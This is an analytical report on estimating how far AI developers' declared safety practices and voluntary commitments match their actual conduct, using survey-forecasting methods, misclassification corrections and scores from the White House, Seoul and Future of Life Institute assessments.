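Most surveys offer verbal answers such as "definitely" or "probably". If earlier surveys used the same words and someone recorded what people did afterwards, each answer can have its own *weight*, the share of people choosing it who went on to act. The forecast is then

expected share who act = (share choosing answer 1 × weight 1) + (share choosing answer 2 × weight 2) + …

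Suppose 10% of people say they will definitely buy a product, 20% say they probably will, 30% say they might, and 40% say they won't. In earlier surveys, 75% of the "definitely" group bought, as did 25% of the "probably" group, 10% of the "might" group and none of the rest. The forecast is 7.5% + 5% + 3% + 0%, or 15.5%. Counting everyone in the "definitely" and "probably" groups as a buyer would give 30%.

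Market researchers have traditionally given no weight to the two lowest answers on a five-point scale, according to the vendor BioTrak. That is risky when most people choose those answers. If 5% of the 40% who said they wouldn't buy did so anyway, the share of people buying would rise from 15.5% to 17.5%. Juster's study of households and Rogers and Aida's study of voters both show how often people do something after saying they won't.

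Weights also depend on the kind of product and respondent they were derived from, so weights derived from shoppers are of little use for interpreting the phrases in a developer's policy.

### Separating a poor answer from a change of mind

A weight corrects for every source of error at once, so it can't show why people who said they would "definitely" buy didn't. In 1979 the marketing scholar Donald Morrison proposed a model that separates three sources of error: people may report their intentions inaccurately, they may change their minds after the survey, and the group's stated intentions may be too high or too low on average.

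Morrison treated an answer on an eleven-point scale as a noisy measurement. Someone whose true chance of buying is 60% will choose 6 on average, but on a given day might choose 5 or 8. An extreme answer is therefore likely to be partly an accident, and the best estimate of the true intention lies between the answer and the group's average. Let *x* be the answer written as a probability, *m* the average true intention in the group, and *r* the reliability of the answers, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. The best estimate of the true intention is

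*m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*).

Next, a share *c* of people change their minds after the survey. Morrison assumed that their new intentions are spread like those of the whole group, so on average they return to *m*. Finally, if the group tends to overstate its chance of buying by an amount *d*, the forecaster subtracts it. The whole formula is

chance of acting = *m* + (1 − *c*) × *r* × (*x* − *m*) − *d*.

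Suppose a group's average answer is 40%, reliability is two-thirds, a quarter of people change their minds, and overstatement is 10 percentage points. If someone answers 80%, the best estimate of their true intention is about 67%. Allowing for changes of mind lowers this to 60%, and removing the overstatement leaves a forecast of 50%. The same steps turn an answer of 10% into a forecast of 15%, so a 70-point gap between answers becomes a 35-point gap between forecasts.

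The formula gives a straight line, so each extra point on the scale raises the forecast by the same amount. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, checked this against several sets of data. A straight line fitted the data for durable goods, but the data for branded packaged goods showed a threshold, so a line with a bend fitted them better. They also found that when a study asked people the same question twice, the answers were about as inconsistent as Morrison's assumptions imply. Researchers can estimate *r* by asking twice within a short time, because few people will have changed their minds in between.

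Morrison's model uses *d* to make the average come out right but doesn't explain it. In 1995 Albert Bemmaor proposed that people who intend to buy may change their minds at a different rate from people who don't. Suppose 40 people each have a 90% chance of buying and 60 people each have a 10% chance, so the expected number of buyers is 42. If half of each group changes its mind, and their new chances of buying average 42%, the expected number is still 42, because the losses in one group balance the gains in the other. But if half of the intenders and only a tenth of the others change their minds, the expected number falls to about 34, and the survey overstates sales even though everyone answered accurately.

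Something similar could happen with safety promises. If developers that have promised a costly measure often drop it, while those that haven't promised it rarely adopt it, the promises will overstate later practice even if every promise was sincere. Bemmaor's model also gives upper and lower limits on the share of people who will buy. The actual share fell within those limits except in cases such as new products and business markets. AI developers are closer to these exceptions because they are businesses making decisions about unfamiliar practices.

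Later work allows for intentions that are biased and that change over time. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, by Sun and Morwitz, accounts for both in a unified model. All these models need either repeated answers from the same people or answers matched to outcomes. With one survey and no outcomes, there is no way to calculate whether a company misreported its current practice or reported it accurately and later dropped it.

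### Plans that come with an amount

Some intentions are amounts, such as a budget or a number of testing days. For these a forecaster can use the *realisation ratio*, the amount actually done divided by the amount earlier planned:

forecast = new plan × average of past realisation ratios

If an organisation's past ratios of outcome to plan are 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, their average is 0.90, and a new plan of 100 becomes a forecast of 90. Applying the lowest and highest ratios gives a range of 80 to 100. If the new ratio comes from the same source as the three old ones, it has an even chance of falling outside their range.

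The Australian Bureau of Statistics has worked with these ratios for decades. Every quarter it asks businesses what they have spent on buildings and equipment and what they expect to spend. For each financial year, which ends in June, it publishes seven estimates. Estimate 1 consists entirely of plans that firms report five to six months before the year begins. Actual spending then replaces planned spending quarter by quarter until Estimate 7, which is the final total. The Bureau's *Predicting Private New Capital Expenditure Using Expectations Data* (1994) gives the ratios for twelve years, five of which appear here.

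| Year ending June | Plans made 5–6 months before the year (Estimate 1) | Plans made at the start of the year (Estimate 3) | Spending so far plus plans, 6–7 months in (Estimate 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1986 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 1989 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 1992 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1993 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

Firms spent more than they had first planned in all twelve years, by between 3% and 67%. The ratio of actual to planned spending rose when the economy was growing strongly and fell in slowdowns. It was closer to 1 for estimates made later in the year, partly because those estimates include money that firms had already spent.

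The high ratios came partly from the many small firms that said they would spend nothing and then had to replace broken equipment. Among firms that both planned and spent something, those with more than 140 employees usually spent less than they had planned, perhaps because they had reported the most their budgets allowed. For firms with at least 276 employees, the ratio for the half-year to June 1991 was 1.25 if the Bureau counted all of them, but 0.78 if it left out those reporting a zero. A forecaster who applied the first ratio to a large firm with a definite plan would have raised the forecast by a quarter instead of cutting it by about a fifth. The method also fails for a firm that planned to spend nothing, because such a firm has no ratio of its own.

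The choice of past ratios can determine whether a forecast shows investment rising or falling. In September 1993, firms' spending so far plus their plans for the rest of the year came to A$25,586 million. The Bureau multiplied this by the previous year's ratio of 1.01 and got A$25,891 million, a rise of 0.3% on the year before. Using the average ratio of the past five years, 0.99, it got A$25,330 million, a fall of 1.8%.

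The Bureau found that the previous year's realisation ratio generally gave smaller errors than the five-year average. For total investment forecast from Estimate 1, the typical errors were 15.6% and 19.7% respectively. *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) explains that the Bureau had stopped publishing projections based on the five-year average because such an average describes conditions about two and a half years earlier, which makes it misleading just when the economy turns. The Bureau decided to publish all the past ratios and let users choose.

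The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) compared five methods, including both of those, and found that the average over the whole record generally did best. Two of the other methods used regression to let the ratio change over time, and one of these included a measure of business conditions. They did no better, although ratios clearly move with the economy. The Reserve Bank suggests this may be because the changes that matter become visible only after firms have answered the survey. The Bureau's comparison didn't include an average over the whole record, so the two institutions' findings differ less than they seem to.

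Before the 2025–26 financial year, Australian firms planned A$148.0 billion of capital expenditure, according to investingLive's *Australian Q3 headline capex -0.2% q/q (expected +0.8%)*. Newsquawk's *Australian Private Capital Expenditure for 2025-26 (AUD)(Estimate 7) 210.0B (Prev. 207.6B)* reported that they spent A$210.0 billion, or 1.42 times the plan. For the years from 1989 to 2020, CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure* puts the median ratio of actual to planned spending at 1.265, with a low of 0.97 and a high of 1.59. Multiplying the plan by the median ratio would have given a forecast of A$187 billion and cut the error from A$62 billion to A$23 billion. The low and high ratios would have given a range of A$144 billion to A$235 billion, which includes the actual figure.

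But a forecaster could have done almost as well without asking firms about their plans for 2025–26. When firms first gave those plans, the latest estimate for the year already under way was A$183.4 billion. A forecast that spending would stay at that level would have been off by A$27 billion. The Reserve Bank similarly found in its tests that, for non-mining investment as measured in the national accounts, forecasts based on the first three estimates were no better than assuming average past growth.

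### Combining intentions with past behaviour

Regression goes further by estimating how much an intention adds once the forecaster knows the respondent's record. It needs many past cases, each with a stated intention, a measure of earlier behaviour and an outcome. Pollsters use this approach in *likely-voter models*, which estimate each person's chance of turning out. A common form is logistic regression, which adds up points for each piece of information and converts the total into a probability *p*:

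score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 if the person says yes) + *b*₂ × (1 if the person voted before)

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A computer calculates the values of *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that best fit the past cases. Suppose they are −1, 1 and 2, so that having voted before counts twice as much as saying yes.

| | Did not vote before | Voted before |
|---|---|---|
| Says no | score −1, chance 27% | score 1, chance 73% |
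| Says yes | score 0, chance 50% | score 2, chance 88% |

Saying yes raises the chance of voting by 23 percentage points for someone who didn't vote before and by 15 for someone who did. These numbers are invented, but Rogers and Aida found a similar pattern among real voters.

In this model, the previous voter who says no has a 73% chance of voting. Manski assumes that respondents are honest and well informed, so anyone with a chance above 50% would say yes. The model and his assumption can't both be right. As Manski points out, his assumption means the chance of acting must be at least 50% for everyone who says yes and at most 50% for everyone who says no, whatever else the forecaster knows about them. An ordinary logistic regression isn't bound by those limits. The evidence from Rogers and Aida's regular voters favours the regression, because most of those who said they wouldn't vote did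 vote.

A regression can also give a developer's record more weight than its promises, or less. But it estimates a separate weight for each piece of information, and those weights depend more on chance when there are fewer past cases.

### Checking the forecast on new cases

Any of these methods will look more accurate on the cases used to set its numbers than on new ones. For example, the realisation ratios of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 average 0.90 and differ from that average by 0.10, 0 and 0.10, an average error of about 0.07. A fairer check leaves out one ratio at a time and forecasts it from the average of the other two. The forecast for 0.80 is then 0.95, an error of 0.15. The errors for 0.90 and 1.00 are 0 and 0.15, so the average error is 0.10 rather than 0.07.

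When the record is short, a forecaster can test a method by leaving out one case at a time and predicting it from the others, but the case left out has to be separate from the rest. Five promises by one developer may all depend on the same executives and budget. To test how well the method works for a new developer, the forecaster has to leave out all five together.

The Reserve Bank used a stricter test in which each forecast used only data from earlier years, as a real forecast must. It started with eleven years of data, forecast the next year, then added that year's result before forecasting the one after. Applying this test to promises means fixing the weights before anyone knows the outcome.

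When the outcome is yes or no, we can compare the methods using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose the turnout regression gives three new people chances of voting of 88%, 50% and 27%. The first two had said they would vote and the third had said they would not, but only the first votes.

| | Regression | Squared error | Taking answers at face value | Squared error |
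|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, votes | 0.88 | 0.014 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2, does not vote | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3, does not vote | 0.27 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.11 | | 0.33 |

The regression has a much better score, but three cases are very little evidence. If the second person had voted, the regression would still have scored 0.11, but taking the answers at face value would have scored a perfect 0, reversing the ranking. A Brier score from a handful of promises can show that a forecast is badly wrong, but it can't reliably show which of two reasonable forecasts is better.

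### When the survey changes the behaviour

A method may pass these tests and still fail on people who never took the survey. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) argued that answering a question about intentions makes people more likely to act on them. Researchers usually estimate the link between intentions and behaviour using people who answered a survey, so their corrections may give intentions too much weight when applied to everyone else.

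To test this, the researchers recorded the purchases of consumers who took a survey and of a similar group who did not. The second group had not stated any intentions, so the researchers had to estimate them. As they explain on MarketingProfs, they first worked out how the surveyed consumers' stated intentions related to their demographic details and past behaviour. They then used that relationship to estimate both groups' intentions, and compared how well the estimates predicted what each group bought afterwards.

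In three large field studies, the correlation between these estimated intentions and later purchases was on average 58% greater among surveyed consumers than among unsurveyed ones. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 without a survey, it would be about 0.47 with one, and intentions would account for 22% of the variation in behaviour instead of 9%. One of the studies also examined why, and found that the survey had made people act more consistently on the intentions they already had. Social norms and changes in intentions did not explain the effect in that study.

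These studies were about shoppers, so the 58% can't be applied to companies, but there are reasons to expect that surveys affect companies too. An employee filling in a form about outside testing may discover that nobody is in charge of it, and a manager who knows the answer will be published may then appoint someone. This isn't a problem for a forecast about the same companies answering the same public survey, because the survey's influence is part of what the forecaster wants to predict. The correction becomes doubtful if the answers stop being public, or if the forecaster applies it to a developer that has published a policy but hasn't answered the survey.

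The four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey can't serve as a comparison group because they chose not to reply. A proper test would send the survey to a random selection of developers and track the conduct of all developers, surveyed or not, using other evidence. With only nine companies in the Index, even that test would detect only a very large effect.

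## How is the gap between declared and actual conduct measured?

To correct for errors in declarations, a forecaster needs to know how often declarations of that kind are wrong. For statements of present practice, this means checking some of the answers against independent evidence. Epidemiologists check cheap medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result in this way, and their method also works for surveys of companies.

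### Checking a sample of the answers

Suppose a survey asks developers whether outside experts test each new model before release. An auditor then checks the records of a random sample of those developers to see which ones have this practice. The question's *sensitivity* is the share of developers with the practice who answered yes. Its *specificity* is the share of developers without the practice who answered no. Exaggeration lowers specificity because developers without the practice answer yes.

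The yeses in the survey come from both groups:

declared share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in the same way:

true share = (declared share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

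Suppose 80% of developers declare the practice and the sensitivity of those declarations is 0.95. If specificity is 0.5, the true share of developers following the practice is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%. If specificity is 0.3, the true share is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%.

The same numbers give the chance that a developer that declares a practice actually has it. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this the positive predictive value, which equals sensitivity × true share ÷ declared share. It is also the *q* that a forecaster needs to predict whether a declared practice will exist later.

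| Specificity | True share, if 80% say yes | Chance that a yes is true (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Moderate exaggeration changes the estimate little. At a specificity of 0.7, three in ten developers without the practice falsely claim it, yet the true share is only three points below the declared one. As specificity falls further, the estimated true share drops quickly. Below 0.2, more than 80% of developers would say yes even if none had the practice, so the formula gives an impossible negative share. Edwards and colleagues note that such results rule out some combinations of error rates, so a forecaster can learn a little about specificity from the survey alone.

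The error rates for AI developers are unknown, and the figures above are only illustrations. An audit could estimate the rates, but the estimates would be rough because there are so few developers. If an auditor found four developers without the practice and two of them had said no, specificity would be 0.5. If one of the four had answered differently, specificity would be 0.25 or 0.75, and the corrected share would be 25% or 79% instead of 67%.

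Medical researchers face the same problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of the uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

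The error rates also have to come from respondents like those in the survey. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the application at hand. An audit of volunteers would probably not meet this requirement, because developers that describe their practices accurately are more likely to agree to an audit, so the results would underestimate how common exaggeration is.

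### Correction factors for hypothetical answers

Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as an unspoilt coastline. People don't have to pay the amount they name, and it tends to be more than they would actually pay. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*. A conditional commitment is open to the same error, because the developer is describing what it would do in a situation it hasn't yet faced.

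The usual way to correct hypothetical answers is to ask the same people, or two similar groups, a question once hypothetically and once with real money. If people say they would pay $30 on average but actually pay $10, the correction factor is one third, so a hypothetical $60 in the next survey becomes a forecast of $20. In 1994, Blackburn, Harrison and Rutström proposed a more flexible version in which the correction depends on the respondent's characteristics.

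But the bias varies a great deal. An expert panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested halving hypothetical values. Harrison and Rutström later found that people overstated their values in 34 of 39 comparisons, by about 338% on average. Halving an answer that is 338% too high still leaves it more than twice the real amount.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies to find out what affects the gap between hypothetical and actual values. The gap was smaller for private goods than for public ones, and smaller when people said what they would pay for something than when they said what they would accept for giving it up. A later meta-analysis, *Explaining Disparities between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values*, took the same approach with a 29%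 larger data set. A correction factor estimated from people buying chocolate could therefore be badly wrong for people valuing a coastline, and there is even less reason to expect it to work for a company promising to withhold a model.

With yes-or-no answers, multiplying the declared share by a fixed factor can give the wrong true share even if respondents exaggerate exactly as much as before. Suppose 95% of developers with a practice say they have it (a sensitivity of 0.95), and so do 70% of those without it (a specificity of 0.3). If 80% say yes, the true share is 40%, or half the declared share. If 90% say yes to a second question with the same error rates, halving gives 45%, but the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 80%. The ratio changes because only developers without the practice can claim it falsely, and there are fewer of them in the second case.

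The error rates probably differ between questions, because some false claims are easier to catch than others. Anyone who asks for a copy will catch a company that falsely claims to have published a whistleblowing policy, but a company that falsely claims its staff feel safe using the policy is much less likely to be caught. A correction based on the first kind of claim would therefore underestimate how often the second kind is false.

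### When the check is a search of public documents

Outsiders can't audit AI companies' records, so most checks rely on what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. A company got 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

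Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can mean either that the company doesn't have the practice or that it hasn't published evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons to withhold details about some of the others. A full account of how a company guards its *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help someone steal them, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government.

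The score is therefore a product of two unknowns:

documented share = share with the practice × share of those that publish evidence

A documented share of 40% could mean that 40% of companies have the practice and all of them publish evidence of it, or that 80% have it and half of those publish evidence. Scoring more companies would not show which is true.

The mixture does more harm if someone uses documents to test whether survey answers are honest. Suppose eight of ten developers have a practice, all ten answer truthfully, and four publish evidence. Someone relying on the documents would count the other six as lacking the practice, and so treat the four truthful yes answers among them as false. The survey's specificity would appear to be two in six, or 0.33, when it is really 1. Its sensitivity would appear to be 1, because all four developers with published evidence said yes. With these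 rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a "corrected" share of 40%, half the true figure.

Scores based on documents can also make a company's conduct look better than it is. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company also did something contradictory. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scoring also takes judgement. Two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and vague wording in the commitments was a main reason they disagreed on the rest.

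Developers can fairly object that a search of public documents misses their internal work. When the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they were meeting their commitments, Amazon said it had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" on its Nova models. Google said it kept testing its most advanced models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. If these accounts are accurate, a low score for missing documents would understate what the companies do.

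The reply is a good reason not to treat a zero as proof of bad practice, but it doesn't show that the practice is good. Amazon's description of its testing is another declaration, which outsiders are no better able to check than a survey answer. The Future of Life Institute concedes in its Index that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, so it does not try to grade companies on how much they invest in protecting model weights.

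### Testers, whistleblowers and incidents

Outside testers can confirm some things that documents leave open, such as how many days of access they had. In August 2025 British lawmakers complained that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model gave no substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that the company wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The institute would have known whether it tested the model, so it could have settled this dispute.

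Outside testers see only what the developer gives them, and some depend on it for money. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies to describe their financial and governance ties to each evaluator. The institute later reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid outside testers, and that other developers disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. Testing can also finish after a model is already in use. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The testers could truthfully say they had tested the model before its public release, but we would learn little from their work about the risks during those earlier weeks.

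Whistleblowers can describe what happened inside a company. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An insider told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A document search would not have turned this up, because a company can truthfully publish that it tested a model without saying how hurried the testing was. Still, this is one person's account, and people with complaints have more reason to come forward than people without them.

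A lack of whistleblowers is much harder to interpret, because staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak up. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some of the Index's reviewers found little to evaluate, while others counted the absence of reported retaliation in the companies' favour. The reviewers judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. If a company suppresses dissent effectively, there will be no reported cases to count against it.

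Incident reports have a similar weakness, because undiscovered incidents go unreported. They are also better evidence of whether a safeguard worked than of whether it existed, since a developer may have tested a model just as it said and still missed the fault. An incident report can show a reporting gap only if it includes details of what the developer was doing at the time, such as which monitoring was switched on.

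Documents and whistleblower reports tend to mislead in different directions. A good document can confirm that a practice exists, but developers may also follow practices they haven't documented, so forecasters who rely on documents alone will underrate secretive developers. A credible whistleblower can show that a practice was missing or rushed, but many problems may never be reported, and forecasters who rely on scandals alone will overrate the same developers.

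### Putting a promise to the test

Outsiders can check some promises by trying them out. One of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 was to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a robust reporting mechanism would let companies find and fix problems quickly, even after release. The full text of the commitments called for bounties, contests or prizes for people who report unsafe behaviour in a model. The UK government separately asked companies for clear, public procedures for receiving such reports.

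In February 2024 an independent reviewer looked up the procedures of companies that had made these promises and sent them test reports. The reviewer scored each company out of 20, with separate scores for Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Google and Nvidia got full marks, Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 18, Anthropic got 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. The median of the 16 scores was 12.

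A company could score 17 points by listing a contact address and answering messages, but only four of the 16 companies scored that high. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, so they were clearly able to publish an address. Companies handled reports about ordinary cybersecurity better than reports about their models' behaviour. That fits the idea that well-practised routines are more reliable than new promises, although companies may also take cybersecurity more seriously.

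The main difficulty in testing conditional commitments is that the condition may never arise. The trial avoided this because a promise to deal with vulnerability reports applies whenever someone sends one, which the reviewer could easily do. Sending a report can also reveal that nobody reads the contact address, whereas a document search would count that address as a success.

However, one person ran this exercise at one point in time, and the score combined how easy a procedure was to find with how well it worked. We can't infer from a low score how likely a company is to ignore a serious report. Staff might act faster on a dangerous flaw than on a harmless test, or they might stall because the flaw is embarrassing. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites a case in which genuine reports also got little response. Boucher and colleagues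 had told companies that a single hidden change in text encoding could compromise their commercial language systems.

Piao and colleagues read the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no established policy on vulnerability reports, and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Their review covers far more companies than the 2024 trial but shows only what the policies contain. A forecaster would want both kinds of evidence for the same companies, because together they would show how often a written procedure works when someone uses it.

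Testing a company's reporting channel directly is better than waiting for genuine reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. A company may receive no complaints about its reporting channel because hardly anyone dares to use it.

Few safety promises can be tested this way. A journalist could ask for a whistleblowing policy that a company says is public, and an outside expert could apply for the model access that a company says it offers. But nobody should test a developer's promise to stop at a danger threshold by pushing a model past it.

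### Companies that don't answer

All these checks start from a declaration, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, four of the nine companies in the 2026 Index, did not answer the survey. xAI had answered before.

Publishing a safety framework is the one practice on which the survey's respondents can be compared with the companies that didn't answer, because it is public by nature. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published a framework, and the other four companies have not. Four of the five respondents (80%) therefore have one, compared with only one of the four companies that didn't answer. Generalising from the respondents would lead a reader to expect about seven of the nine companies to have a framework, when only five do.

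Most practices in the survey have no such public record, so the safest approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of companies that have each practice. If four of the five respondents have a practice, the lowest share is four in nine, or 44%, which assumes that none of the four companies that didn't respond has it. The highest is eight in nine, or 89%, which assumes that all four do. The range is always as wide as the share of companies that didn't respond. If xAI had responded again, the range would have been 33 percentage points wide instead of 44.

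False answers shift the whole range. The table again shows the result for four yes answers from five respondents, first at face value and then with the Rogan-Gladen correction at a sensitivity of 0.95.

| Treatment of the answers | Respondents with the practice | Worst case, all nine | Best case, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 4 of 5 | 44% | 89% |
| Specificity 0.5 | 3.3 of 5 | 37% | 81% |
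| Specificity 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 22% | 67% |

If 80% of a survey's respondents claim a practice, anywhere from 22% to 89% of the companies could have it. That range doesn't account for the effect of chance on so few answers.

Readers could reasonably put more weight on the lower half of each range, because all four companies that didn't answer the survey got lower overall scores in the Index than any of the five that did. But the scores overstate the difference, since answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and a company that doesn't answer also gives the reviewers less evidence to credit. Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored only a hundredth of a point below Z.ai, which did.

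Silence may also have causes unrelated to safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the Index's framework didn't suit the way it develops models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. This may explain why Mistral would score badly on some questions, but not why it left the whole form blank when Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered.

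Statisticians often adjust for refusals by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the people who refused. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 women declined the test. Edwards and colleagues reweighted the other 225 by four characteristics, including age and education, and the share testing positive rose only from 5.3% to 5.4%. This method hardly works when only five companies have answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did, so its answers would also have to represent Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and would count for a third of the total. No European company answered, so no respondent could represent Mistral.

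Non-response can also distort comparisons over time. Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, but more than half took part in 2026. If careless companies join later than careful ones, average practice will appear to get worse even if no company changes anything, and it will appear to improve if a careless company drops out. A forecaster measuring change should compare only companies that answered in both years, and report separately on those that joined or left.

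## How have AI developers kept earlier commitments that came due?

AI developers began making joint promises to governments in 2023, so some of those promises have already come due. The largest set is the White House's eight voluntary commitments, which seven companies accepted in July 2023, eight more companies in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to start on them immediately, so compliance can be checked without waiting for a deadline.

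### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% in the revised paper and 52% in the conference abstract. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

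The table shows the share of available points that companies earned on each commitment, calculated from the individual scores. It separates the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, from the other signatories. At the end of 2024, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten others |
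|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share safety information | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
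| Protect model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 74% | 41% |

The abstract gives a lower average for protecting model weights, 17%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores 0% in the paper's introduction but 100% in its table of scores. Either average is the lowest for any commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep their security practices secret, so zero scores here are especially weak evidence of broken promises.

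The high score for marking AI-made content is inflated because many companies got full scores for making no audio or image models, which left them nothing to mark. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%. Excluding this commitment lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%, based on the remaining 26 indicators.

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The July group had only two more months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. Forum members have a larger lead over the other companies, 34 points, but this is almost the same comparison because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. About 3 of the 34 points also come from the scoring itself, because Wang and colleagues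 awarded one indicator largely on the basis of Forum membership.

We can't tell from this whether joining the Forum made companies keep their word, since its members include the developers of the most capable models, which the commitments were mainly about. Membership is still useful for forecasting. A forecaster who knew only that a company was a member would have expected to find public evidence on about three in four indicators, rather than two in five.

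A zero can mean that documents are missing or that the promise didn't apply. The July text covered only models more powerful than the best models then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that released no such model had made no promise about its existing models, but Wang and colleagues still scored its main one.

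Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems, and got no point.

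The 53% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of promises that the average company kept. It also doesn't measure how much the companies did because of the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. And 480 scores from 16 companies are much weaker evidence than 480 separate promises would be.

### The Seoul deadline

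In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check this promise much more easily than most of those made to the White House.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the signatories that had published such a policy. The list dates from between February and August 2025, since it includes xAI's draft but not the fuller version that followed. The table sorts the 16 original signatories by their place in that list. Its last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index, which covers seven of them.

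| Status in METR's list | Original signatories | Status in mid-2026, if in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have one |
| Draft only | xAI | Has a full framework |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | Not covered |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still have none |

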